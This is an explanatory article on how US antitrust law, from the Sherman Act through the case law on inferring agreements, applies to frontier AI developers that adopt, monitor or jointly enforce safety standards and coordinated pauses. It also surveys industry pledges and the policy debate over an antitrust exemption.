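# Adopting an AI Safety Standard and Agreeing to Enforce It: Where Antitrust Law Draws the Line

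## The legal and industrial background

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses, and much of it deals with the risk that competitors will agree with one another instead of competing. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level available, compete for customers and investors. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a departing OpenAI safety researcher's warning that even a responsible lab has rivals who "can still cut corners to catch up". A shared safety standard might relieve some of the pressure to cut corners, but it would also be an agreement between competitors. How firmly the developers can hold one another to it therefore depends largely on antitrust law.

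A standard-setting body, a private organisation that writes and publishes technical or safety standards, might publish a procedure for testing new models before release. If four developers each decide for their own reasons to run the tests, and each can stop at any time without telling the others, US law mostly leaves those decisions alone. But if the same four sign a contract to run the tests, with a $50 million fine for any developer that skips one, they have made an agreement among competitors that limits what each may do. People injured by that agreement can ask a court whether the limit is lawful, even if the public gets exactly the same testing either way. The developers may well win such a case, but they have to be ready to defend it.

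### Why the law stops at agreements

The most important statute here is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. A literal reading would cover most of commercial life, since nearly every contract restricts what someone can do. A plaintiff under Section 1 must show that separate firms agreed, which lawyers call concerted action, and that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

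The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) shows why Section 1 requires an agreement. The league's 32 teams had pooled the licensing of their logos in a jointly run company, which gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence to make team headwear. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its own licence, sued. The teams argued that they were one business for licensing purposes and so could not conspire with themselves. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that when separate firms agree, the market loses "independent centers of decisionmaking" on which competition depends. The requirement is also practical, because an agreement is a distinct event that judges can examine and forbid. If Section 1 also covered what a firm restrains on its own, judges would have to review almost every internal business decision, and firms might compete less hard for fear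 of being sued. A single firm's conduct falls instead under Section 2 of the Act, and only if the firm monopolises a market or threatens to.

The case also shows that the legal form of a safety body counts for little. The Supreme Court cited a 1967 case in which mattress manufacturers controlled a company, Sealy, that assigned each of them a sales territory. Sealy was a separate entity on paper, but the justices treated it as an instrument of the manufacturers. By the same logic, four developers cannot avoid Section 1 by founding a non-profit and having it collect the fines, because a court can treat the non-profit's rules as the developers' agreement if they control it.

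### From the per se rule to the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on how closely the court examines it. The strictest standard is the per se rule, which applies to plain agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. Proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation, and the FTC says the law allows no defence or justification. If the four developers also agreed on a minimum price for access to their models, they could not defend it by calling it a safety measure.

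In a quick look, a court skips the long study of the market because the harm is obvious from the terms of the agreement, and turns more or less directly to the defendants' justification. According to *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022), a law review article, the U.S. Supreme Court created this shortcut over forty years ago to make it easier to condemn obviously anticompetitive agreements. It is less settled whether courts can also use it to approve agreements. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on benefits for college athletes, the Supreme Court remarked that a court can sometimes determine anticompetitive effects "(or lack thereof)" on a quick look. The article treats that parenthesis as a powerful new argument for defendants. This may be too strong, because the justices refused the shortcut to the NCAA, which had monopoly power in its market, and the NCAA lost. The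 parties to a modest testing agreement would still try the argument, since it could end a case early.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. If the plaintiff does, the defendants must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means.

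Many cases fail at that opening step, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) shows. American Express barred merchants from steering customers towards other cards. The federal government and several states sued, and after a seven-week trial they persuaded the district judge that the ban raised the fees merchants paid. But the Supreme Court majority held that a card network serves merchants and cardholders in a single market, so evidence about merchants' fees alone could not prove harm to competition. A plaintiff who challenged the testing contract would similarly have to define the relevant market, which might be frontier models, chatbots or paid access for businesses, and show that the fines made something in that market more expensive, scarcer or worse.

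The choice between these modes can decide a case before anyone hears evidence about safety. A promise to run tests looks like ordinary standard setting, but a promise to stop developing models when a test goes badly looks much more like a limit on output. Felstead warns that courts could readily treat it as one, although it might be the most useful safety measure.

### Who can bring a case

The Justice Department usually enforces the Sherman Act through civil suits, but it can also prosecute violations as crimes. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Courts can impose fines above $100 million if the conspirators' gains or their victims' losses are large enough. Prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing, so a safety contract published by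 its signatories would be an unusual target.

The FTC sues under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 rather than the Sherman Act. The 1914 act bans "unfair methods of competition", which include every violation of the Sherman Act and some other conduct.

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their states' residents under a provision of the U.S. Code that awards three times the total damage. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes. Private parties can sue under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Suits by persons injured* (2024), which allows anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation to recover "threefold the damages", known as treble damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A customer who proves that an unlawful agreement made it overpay by $10 million therefore collects $30 million. Plaintiffs have four years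 to sue from the time their claim arises. Some have already sued over AI, including the group of chatbot subscribers who brought *Buist v. Anthropic* in September 2026.

Unless Congress grants an exemption, no single office can promise the developers that nobody will sue them, because there are so many possible plaintiffs. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but a customer with a grievance can still sue.

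Companies currently have little general guidance on collaborating with competitors. In December 2024 the two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on the subject, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. Felstead argues that the resulting uncertainty can stop cautious companies from cooperating, even where the cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition-policy journal ProMarket, takes this as a sign of some sympathy for cooperation on hard technical problems.

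### What a standard does for buyers and rivals

A hospital buying an AI system has no practical way to check for itself whether the model will leak patient records under attack. If the developer has passed a known test, the hospital learns something useful and can compare sellers. *Competitive Aspects of Collaborative Standard Setting* (2010), a paper the FTC and DOJ wrote for the OECD, credits standards with making products cheaper to produce and more valuable to consumers. Rivals also gain, because they pool what they know and avoid the expense of backing competing standards until one wins.

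The details of a standard affect competition. US agencies prefer performance standards, which set the result and leave the method open, to design standards, which prescribe the method. A small developer can choose how to comply with a rule that models must refuse to help with biological weapons, but a rule that every developer must run a particular test on a certain scale of hardware may favor companies that already own the hardware.

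Standard setting raises antitrust suspicion because the people who know enough to write a standard usually work for the firms that will have to follow it, and those firms can profit if a competitor fails. The agencies see a drawback even in honest standard setting, because an agreement among competitors replaces a choice that customers would otherwise have made. *Cooperative Standard Setting*, a chapter of the *Handbook on the Antitrust Aspects of Standard Setting*, sorts the resulting lawsuits into claims of collusion, where the standard helps rivals coordinate, and claims of exclusion, where it shuts someone out.

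Excluding a competitor through a safety standard can take very little effort. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote safety codes for boilers. A company persuaded the chairman of one of the society's subcommittees to write a letter that wrongly described a safety device made by a competitor, Hydrolevel, as unsafe, and then used the letter to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the society itself, which had no meaningful safeguards against that kind of abuse. In a 1961 case, the maker of Radiant gas burners alleged that the American Gas Association had failed its product on tests that were not objective, and that the utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for any burner without a certificate. The lower court had dismissed the complaint, but the Supreme Court revived it because a company cannot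 sell even a good burner if customers cannot get gas for it.

The FTC and DOJ count only a handful of findings of antitrust liability for standard setting, although US bodies have set a vast number of standards. The agencies apply the rule of reason unless the process is a sham to cover price fixing or bid rigging. The Supreme Court observed in *Allied Tube* (1988) that private safety standards can have significant procompetitive advantages if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps out the bias of interested members.

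The same suspicion has already arisen in AI, over an arrangement that is not a standard. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 companies exclusive early access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair security flaws in critical software. Singh argues that the programme could amount to a concerted refusal to deal, because Google and the security firm CrowdStrike could protect their products while smaller competitors had no access. This is a claim about legal risk, and much would depend on why Anthropic chose those companies. But it shows how an antitrust lawyer might view a consortium with a plausible safety purpose.

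### The promises AI companies have made

Very few of the promises AI companies have made so far resemble the contract with the fines. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

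Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores measure what an outsider can confirm, and a company may protect its weights well but have good reason not to describe how.

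Those pledges outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Its obligations are moral rather than legal, as the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, indicates. In December the signatories agreed to dates. By the end of 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The 2023 pledges did not provide for anyone to check compliance. However, *White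 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the new pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. They also give competitors no right to collect money if a signatory breaks them.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, with sixteen companies signed up. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company cannot bring the risks below those thresholds, it is not to develop or deploy the model at all. That is a serious promise, but the company sets the thresholds, makes the first judgment on whether a model has crossed them, and may revise its approach if it explains the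 change in public. It also commits to giving information to the public and its home government, but the text provides no sanction for breaking any of these commitments.

The commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories in February 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the call for lacking enforcement power. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse covers in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

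The safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised are company documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The earliest date from September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. These frameworks are close to pure independent adoption because each company writes its own rules, monitors itself and can amend them. The FTC, whose statute also bans deceptive practices, might act against a company that misleads the public about following its framework, but competitors have no official role in enforcing it. Outside monitoring may instead come through California's proposals of November 2026, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as sweeping and which include independent monitors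 inside the labs.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers work together on safety. Wang and colleagues name six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These six also scored highest on the White House pledges, each with at least 60%. Membership may have helped, or the Forum may have attracted the companies with the largest safety staffs. The Forum appears to have no power to audit or fine anyone. One hint of this is that three members have been planning another organisation to do more. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

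*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It also reports that the planners modeled the Authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is incomplete because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, as Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) points out. The planners had not set out the Authority's enforcement powers, which are its most important feature for antitrust purposes.

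The table below ranks the four developers' options by how binding they are. Most existing AI pledges belong in the first three rows. Conduct from the fourth row on is clearly concerted action, though a plaintiff may try to prove that firms in the first three rows had a hidden agreement.

| Arrangement | What the four developers do | What follows if one stops complying |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Nothing yet; the testing procedure is there to read | Nothing, since nobody has promised to use it |
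| Separate adoption | Each decides for itself to run the tests | Nothing from the other three |
| Public pledge | Each tells the public or a government that it will run them | Criticism, and perhaps a deception case |
| Mutual promise | They promise one another to run them | Complaints from the others, or a contract claim if the promise is legally binding |
| Shared monitoring | They appoint one auditor, who reports to all four | The other three find out |
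| Sanctions on members | They let the group fine or expel a member | A fine, or loss of membership |
| Pressure on outsiders | They ask cloud providers and customers to avoid a fifth developer that will not test | A firm that never agreed to anything loses supplies or sales |

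## Three views of enforced safety standards

Hardly anyone objects when a developer adopts a safety standard on its own. The dispute is over collective enforcement, in which firms act together to make one another, or outsiders, comply with a standard. It became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate it. Most of the officials and lawyers who have since taken sides were responding to that idea. A slowdown is harder to defend than a contract to run tests, so some of what they said applies only loosely to such a contract.

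Some critics think the leading firms should not enforce rules on their own market at all. Many antitrust lawyers think judges can already tell a useful arrangement from a disguised cartel. Others think a binding promise between rivals is so exposed to lawsuits that a public body has to authorize it first.

### Enforcement as private government

A safety standard enforced with fines works much like a law. An organization writes the rule, decides whether a company has broken it and sets the penalty. If the leading developers control that organization, they govern a market in which they also compete, and the smaller companies and customers affected by its decisions have no vote.

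In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do not want the companies to stop talking about safety, and they offer a way to structure the talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". In their view, the talks are a stopgap, and public officials should make the lasting decisions about the pace of AI.

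FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a more economic version of the complaint at Georgetown University on 15 September. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for a host of regulations and an exemption at the same time, and that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson did not explain why the combination is worse than either request alone, but together they would weaken competition from both new and existing rivals. Heavy regulation tends to keep newcomers out, because a start-up can afford less compliance work than a large company, and an exemption lets established firms stop racing one another.

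Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal policy on AI. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* presents the remarks as casting doubt on the companies' sincerity. By October, others in the administration shared the suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.

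Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports other critics' warnings that the safety push would sideline American companies that favour open-source models. A reasonable-sounding standard could do this by requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A company that sells access through its own servers can switch the model off, but a company that has published its weights cannot get the copies back. The rule might still be right, since an irreversible release does carry a special risk. But the firms voting for it would also be voting against a competitor's business model, and it would be difficult to tell afterwards whether they had been motivated by safety or by competition.

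Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, makes the most detailed case against self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that each part of Amodei's plan also suits Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf says Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

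Amodei proposes that each frontier developer give embedded evaluators, outside experts from a group such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can threaten enormous fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will sooner or later apply for one. Karpf expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than modern bank supervision.

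A defender of collective enforcement could reply that if outside evaluators are too weak or too friendly, competitors might do better, because OpenAI and Google have a strong incentive to catch Anthropic cheating. A fine that rivals can demand also threatens a company in a way that an evaluator's report does not. But a rival with a strong motive to find violations also has a motive to find them where there are none, which is roughly what happened to Hydrolevel when a competitor used the boiler code against it. Critics of private enforcement can therefore argue that companies police themselves badly and that letting them police one another is dangerous.

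They agree much less about the remedy. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said in October that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Karpf also wants public enforcement and cites Khan's argument that the FTC could already do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. Ferguson, however, sees the regulations that companies request as part of the problem. If Congress passes nothing and the agencies hold back, opposition to private enforcement leaves the country without any enforced standard. Opponents can accept that result if they think a standard run by the incumbents would be worse than none, but someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will find it hard to accept.

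Ferguson and the administration were also attacking an exemption from antitrust law rather than enforced standards in general. Someone who opposes an exemption can still think that a modest testing contract is legal.

### Case-by-case judgment under existing law

Most antitrust specialists who have spoken up seem to be somewhere near that last position. The best evidence is a panel convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, and reported in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber asked its experts to suppose that competing AI firms agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, and it offered two answers. One was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can separate narrow and genuine safety cooperation from naked restraints, which are limits on competition that serve no legitimate joint activity. The other was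 that the firms need an exemption or guidance, because such agreements carry an obvious legal risk whatever the motive.

The most common response was that some guidance from the agencies would help, but not an exemption. The Chamber describes the spread of responses in words rather than numbers and quotes seven of them. In six of the seven, the expert rejects an exemption or prefers guidance to one, and in five, the expert sees a use for some form of guidance. Only one expert quoted is open to an exemption, arguing that any explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would start a "slippery slope". Two experts thought existing law was enough, and one of them added that a standard-setting body might deal with the safety concerns effectively under current law.

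Their reasons for distrusting an exemption are mostly practical. One respondent expected Congress to produce a one-size-fits-all statute that would be incoherent and bad for competition, but also wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. Another pointed out that technology may soon make a statutory rule obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw guidance fairly easily. A third cited the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications" and did not want to make that easier.

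Two versions of the testing contract show what case-by-case judgment would involve. Suppose the four developers agree to run a published test for dangerous biological knowledge before each release, admit any other company on the same terms and fine a member that skips the test. Suppose instead that they agree to release no more than one new model a year each, whatever the tests show, and exchange launch plans to verify compliance. The quota restricts output regardless of danger, and the exchange of plans gives each company information it could use to compete less hard. A judge could tell these contracts apart without a new statute. The difficult cases lie between them, and the most important is probably a pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

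Several respondents to the agencies' 2026 inquiry on competitor collaborations want judges and officials to draw the line in much this way. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that the test should be whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output, shutting out a rival or suppressing innovation, and that it matters little whether competitors coordinate in some formal sense. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, asked the agencies to confirm favourable treatment under the rule of reason for several kinds of collaboration, including safety standardisation, provided they stay "open and nondiscriminatory". That condition would address part of the worry about newcomers. ICLE also wants the agencies to restore a general safe harbour for collaborators whose combined market share is no more than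 20%. This would probably be of little use to the leading developers, whose combined share is likely to exceed 20% in any market for frontier models.

Madhavi Singh, whose concern about Project Glasswing came up earlier, argues in ProMarket that a security coalition of AI companies must not become a front for an illegal cartel. But Singh would have the companies submit their plans to the Justice Department for a business review letter, which the department already issues for joint ventures and exchanges of business information. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

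Those on the companies' side say that developers can do much of the safety work now. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller describes several existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that month that safety work need not wait for an exemption, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

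The Chamber's panel supports this position less firmly than a quick reading suggests. Even if existing law can distinguish a genuine safety agreement from a sham, a court might accept that the developers were sincere and still strike the agreement down because it made models scarcer. One panellist objected to the Chamber's first option for nearly this reason. The panellist thought that the option invites agencies and courts to offset harm to competition with benefits of another kind, that Supreme Court precedent arguably rules this out, and that agencies have no expertise in it.

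The experts who rejected an exemption still differed in their views. One said that the major developers had already proved that they do not operate under the right incentives, and recommended regulation in advance. That expert would leave antitrust law unchanged, but the position is closer to Karpf's than to Altman's.

Case-by-case judgment has a drawback even if the judges get every case right, because companies normally have to act before they get a ruling. The expert who hoped for a standard-setting body admitted that fear of legal risk may discourage useful cooperation, but thought accepting that was worthwhile to keep the law free of special exceptions. How much useful cooperation is lost depends on what the companies would otherwise agree to do.

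### Approval before commitment

If the four developers want their promise to hold when keeping it becomes expensive, each will need to know exactly what the others have promised, and will want a way to check that they comply and to penalize them if they don't. Those arrangements would also be some of the best evidence a plaintiff could use to prove an agreement under Section 1.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues chiefly that the features that might make a coordinated pause effective also establish the existence and terms of a potentially anticompetitive agreement. These features are commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection. Price-fixing cartels need similar features because every member gains by quietly undercutting the others, so the members have to detect cheating and punish it. Judges will have seen monitoring and fines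 among competitors before, usually in cartels.

Felstead accepts Anthropic's argument that a pause by one developer would achieve little, because it would mostly change who is in front. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of technology, called on every lab to pause certain work for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead suggests that none of them could be confident the others would follow. According to an essay Anthropic published in 2026, a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each of these requirements would be a term in a contract between competitors.

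Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the argument to a scheme proposed by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes once the dangerous capability has been studied, precautions are in place, and the models meet set safety thresholds.

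Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, and the legal risk varies a great deal between them:

| Version of the scheme | What the developers do | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They contract with one another to test, notify and pause | Considerable; a court may apply the per se rule |
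| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with one auditor, who can trigger a pause for all | Easier to defend, but still much like a joint limit on output |
| Pausing requirement | They obey a law or regulation | No antitrust violation |

The arrangement with the auditor is the most interesting legally, because no developer signs anything with another developer. Even so, each promises to stop some of its work when a competitor's model fails, which reduces its output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason. Courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to agreements that limit output, but they sometimes decline to when they have little experience with an arrangement or when the product could not exist without some agreement among competitors. Sports leagues are the standard example of the second exception,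 since teams have no match to sell until they agree on the rules. The comparison with AI is rather strained, because companies already build frontier models without an agreement to pause. Inexperience may be the better argument, because no court has much experience with pauses that depend on test results.

OpenAI's charter shows how quickly a company can cross from one category to another. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But it would presumably need the competitor's consent to assist it, and under the charter, the companies would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Such an agreement might turn the unilateral promise into a joint restriction on output, though the charter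 is vague enough that this may never happen.

The argument is stronger for pauses than for tests. If the four developers publish their testing contract, nobody will doubt that they agreed, and the dispute will be over whether testing harmed competition. Harm is easier to argue for a contract to stop building models, because it looks like a limit on output. Effectiveness and legal exposure do rise together, as Felstead says, but how much the exposure rises depends on what the sanctions enforce.

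Companies may still abandon a defensible arrangement for fear of lawsuits, as Felstead warns. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that in-house lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly about security problems, and that small start-ups may be in an even worse position. It adds that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name antitrust worries as a central reason companies do not collaborate more.

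That evidence comes largely from the companies, which have asked the government for relief and could find antitrust law a convenient excuse. Some cooperation has also gone ahead. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and later that year OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. But Felstead observes that the evaluations covered only models that were already public. Work on unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also reveal the most about a company's plans to its competitors.

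Amodei's request follows from the same difficulty, but accounts of its scope differ. AP reports that he wanted a narrow waiver for safety talks, Godoy describes a request for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, and Law360 writes that AI companies are seeking a broad exemption from liability. A waiver for talks alone would let rivals discuss a standard but would not protect them when they enforced it. A broad exemption would protect the enforcement too, and would deserve much more of the suspicion that Ferguson expressed. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to attach an exemption to annual defence legislation.

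Felstead describes antitrust suspicion of agreements between competitors as well founded and does not support a general dispensation for AI companies. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The mildest form would be new guidelines that explain when the agencies would examine a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare also suggested that Congress could create safe harbours for safety collaboration, perhaps modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The cleanest solution would be a statute that obliged developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring, but Felstead considers it the least likely in the near term.

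These remedies protect the companies that rely on them to very different degrees. Guidelines, like business review letters, would not stop customers or competitors from suing, so a company persuaded by Felstead that a binding pause is dangerous might reasonably decide that guidelines are not enough.

### Where the views part

Felstead puts a truly voluntary pause outside Section 1, and few antitrust lawyers would disagree. It is less clear how much contact between rivals amounts to an agreement. Anthropic, for example, has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and a statement like that falls between a private decision and a signed contract. Altman is right that companies need not wait if they can get most of the benefit from public statements and separate decisions. But the legal problem arises almost immediately if other developers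 will not act without a firm promise.

The views also differ over which sanctions matter. Anyone who shares Ferguson's concern for newcomers will look first at whether a penalty reaches companies that never joined. Felstead treats any consequence for defection as further evidence of an agreement, even a fine that members accepted in advance. A lawyer who judges case by case will ask what the sanction is for and whether a milder one would have worked, so a $50 million fine might be acceptable for hiding a dangerous test result but excessive for filing a report late.

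Felstead and the Chamber's most sceptical panellist both doubt that a court may count a lower risk of catastrophe as a justification for an agreement. If they are right, case-by-case judgment can still protect agreements that do little harm to competition or that give buyers a more reliable product. It would do much less to protect a pause that made everyone safer but left customers with fewer and older models.

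The last disagreement is about the role of public authorities. Khan and Karpf want public officials to make and enforce the rules. Felstead would let companies design some arrangements themselves, within limits set by a public body. Most of the Chamber's panel would settle for guidelines or a letter from an agency. Ferguson's warning applies to all of these proposals, because companies that can lobby for an exemption can also lobby over its conditions, and the conditions that suit them best may be impossible for newcomers to meet.

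## When separate adoption becomes an agreement

To find an agreement under Section 1, courts look for a shared commitment to act in a certain way, which does not have to be written, spoken or legally binding. They will infer one from circumstantial evidence if it is strong enough. Four developers that adopt the same test within a month may have made a deal, or each may have read the same published standard and reached the same conclusion. Lawyers call the similar behaviour parallel conduct. It is lawful on its own, even when each firm takes into account what the others are doing.

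Plaintiffs who have no signed contract must prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence, under rules that come mostly from four Supreme Court decisions.

### How courts infer an agreement

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a powerful Texas cinema chain wrote to the local representatives of eight film distributors, asking them to withhold their best films from second-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents in the evening or showed the films in double bills. The letter named all eight addressees, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the demand among themselves. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone would have risked losing business to the other seven,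 but all eight stood to gain if they acted together. The Court added that, even without a prior agreement, it was enough that the distributors knew of an invitation to act together and "gave their adherence to the scheme and participated in it".

Another cinema case, *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Film Distributing* (1954), came out the other way. The owner of a new suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the major distributors for first-run films, but they all refused and kept those films for downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand, remarking that it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of agreement. Each distributor had a good reason to refuse whatever the others did, because downtown cinemas drew larger audiences. In the Texas case, a distributor had good reason to impose the restrictions only if the others did too.

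*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) concerned a manufacturer and its distributors, but courts apply its test to competitors as well. Monsanto dropped Spray-Rite, a discount seller of herbicides, after other distributors complained about its prices. The Supreme Court held that a complaint followed by a termination is weak evidence of an agreement, because manufacturers routinely hear complaints and may act on them for their own reasons. A plaintiff needs evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action. Spray-Rite had evidence that Monsanto had pressed another price-cutter to charge the suggested price and that the distributor had told Monsanto it would. The Court explained in a footnote that following a suggested price is not enough to show an agreement. The manufacturer must also have sought the distributor's assent and received it. By that reasoning, copying a rival's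 testing procedure is not enough to show that a developer has made an agreement. The two companies probably do have one if the rival's policy chief phones to ask whether the developer will run the tests and the developer says yes.

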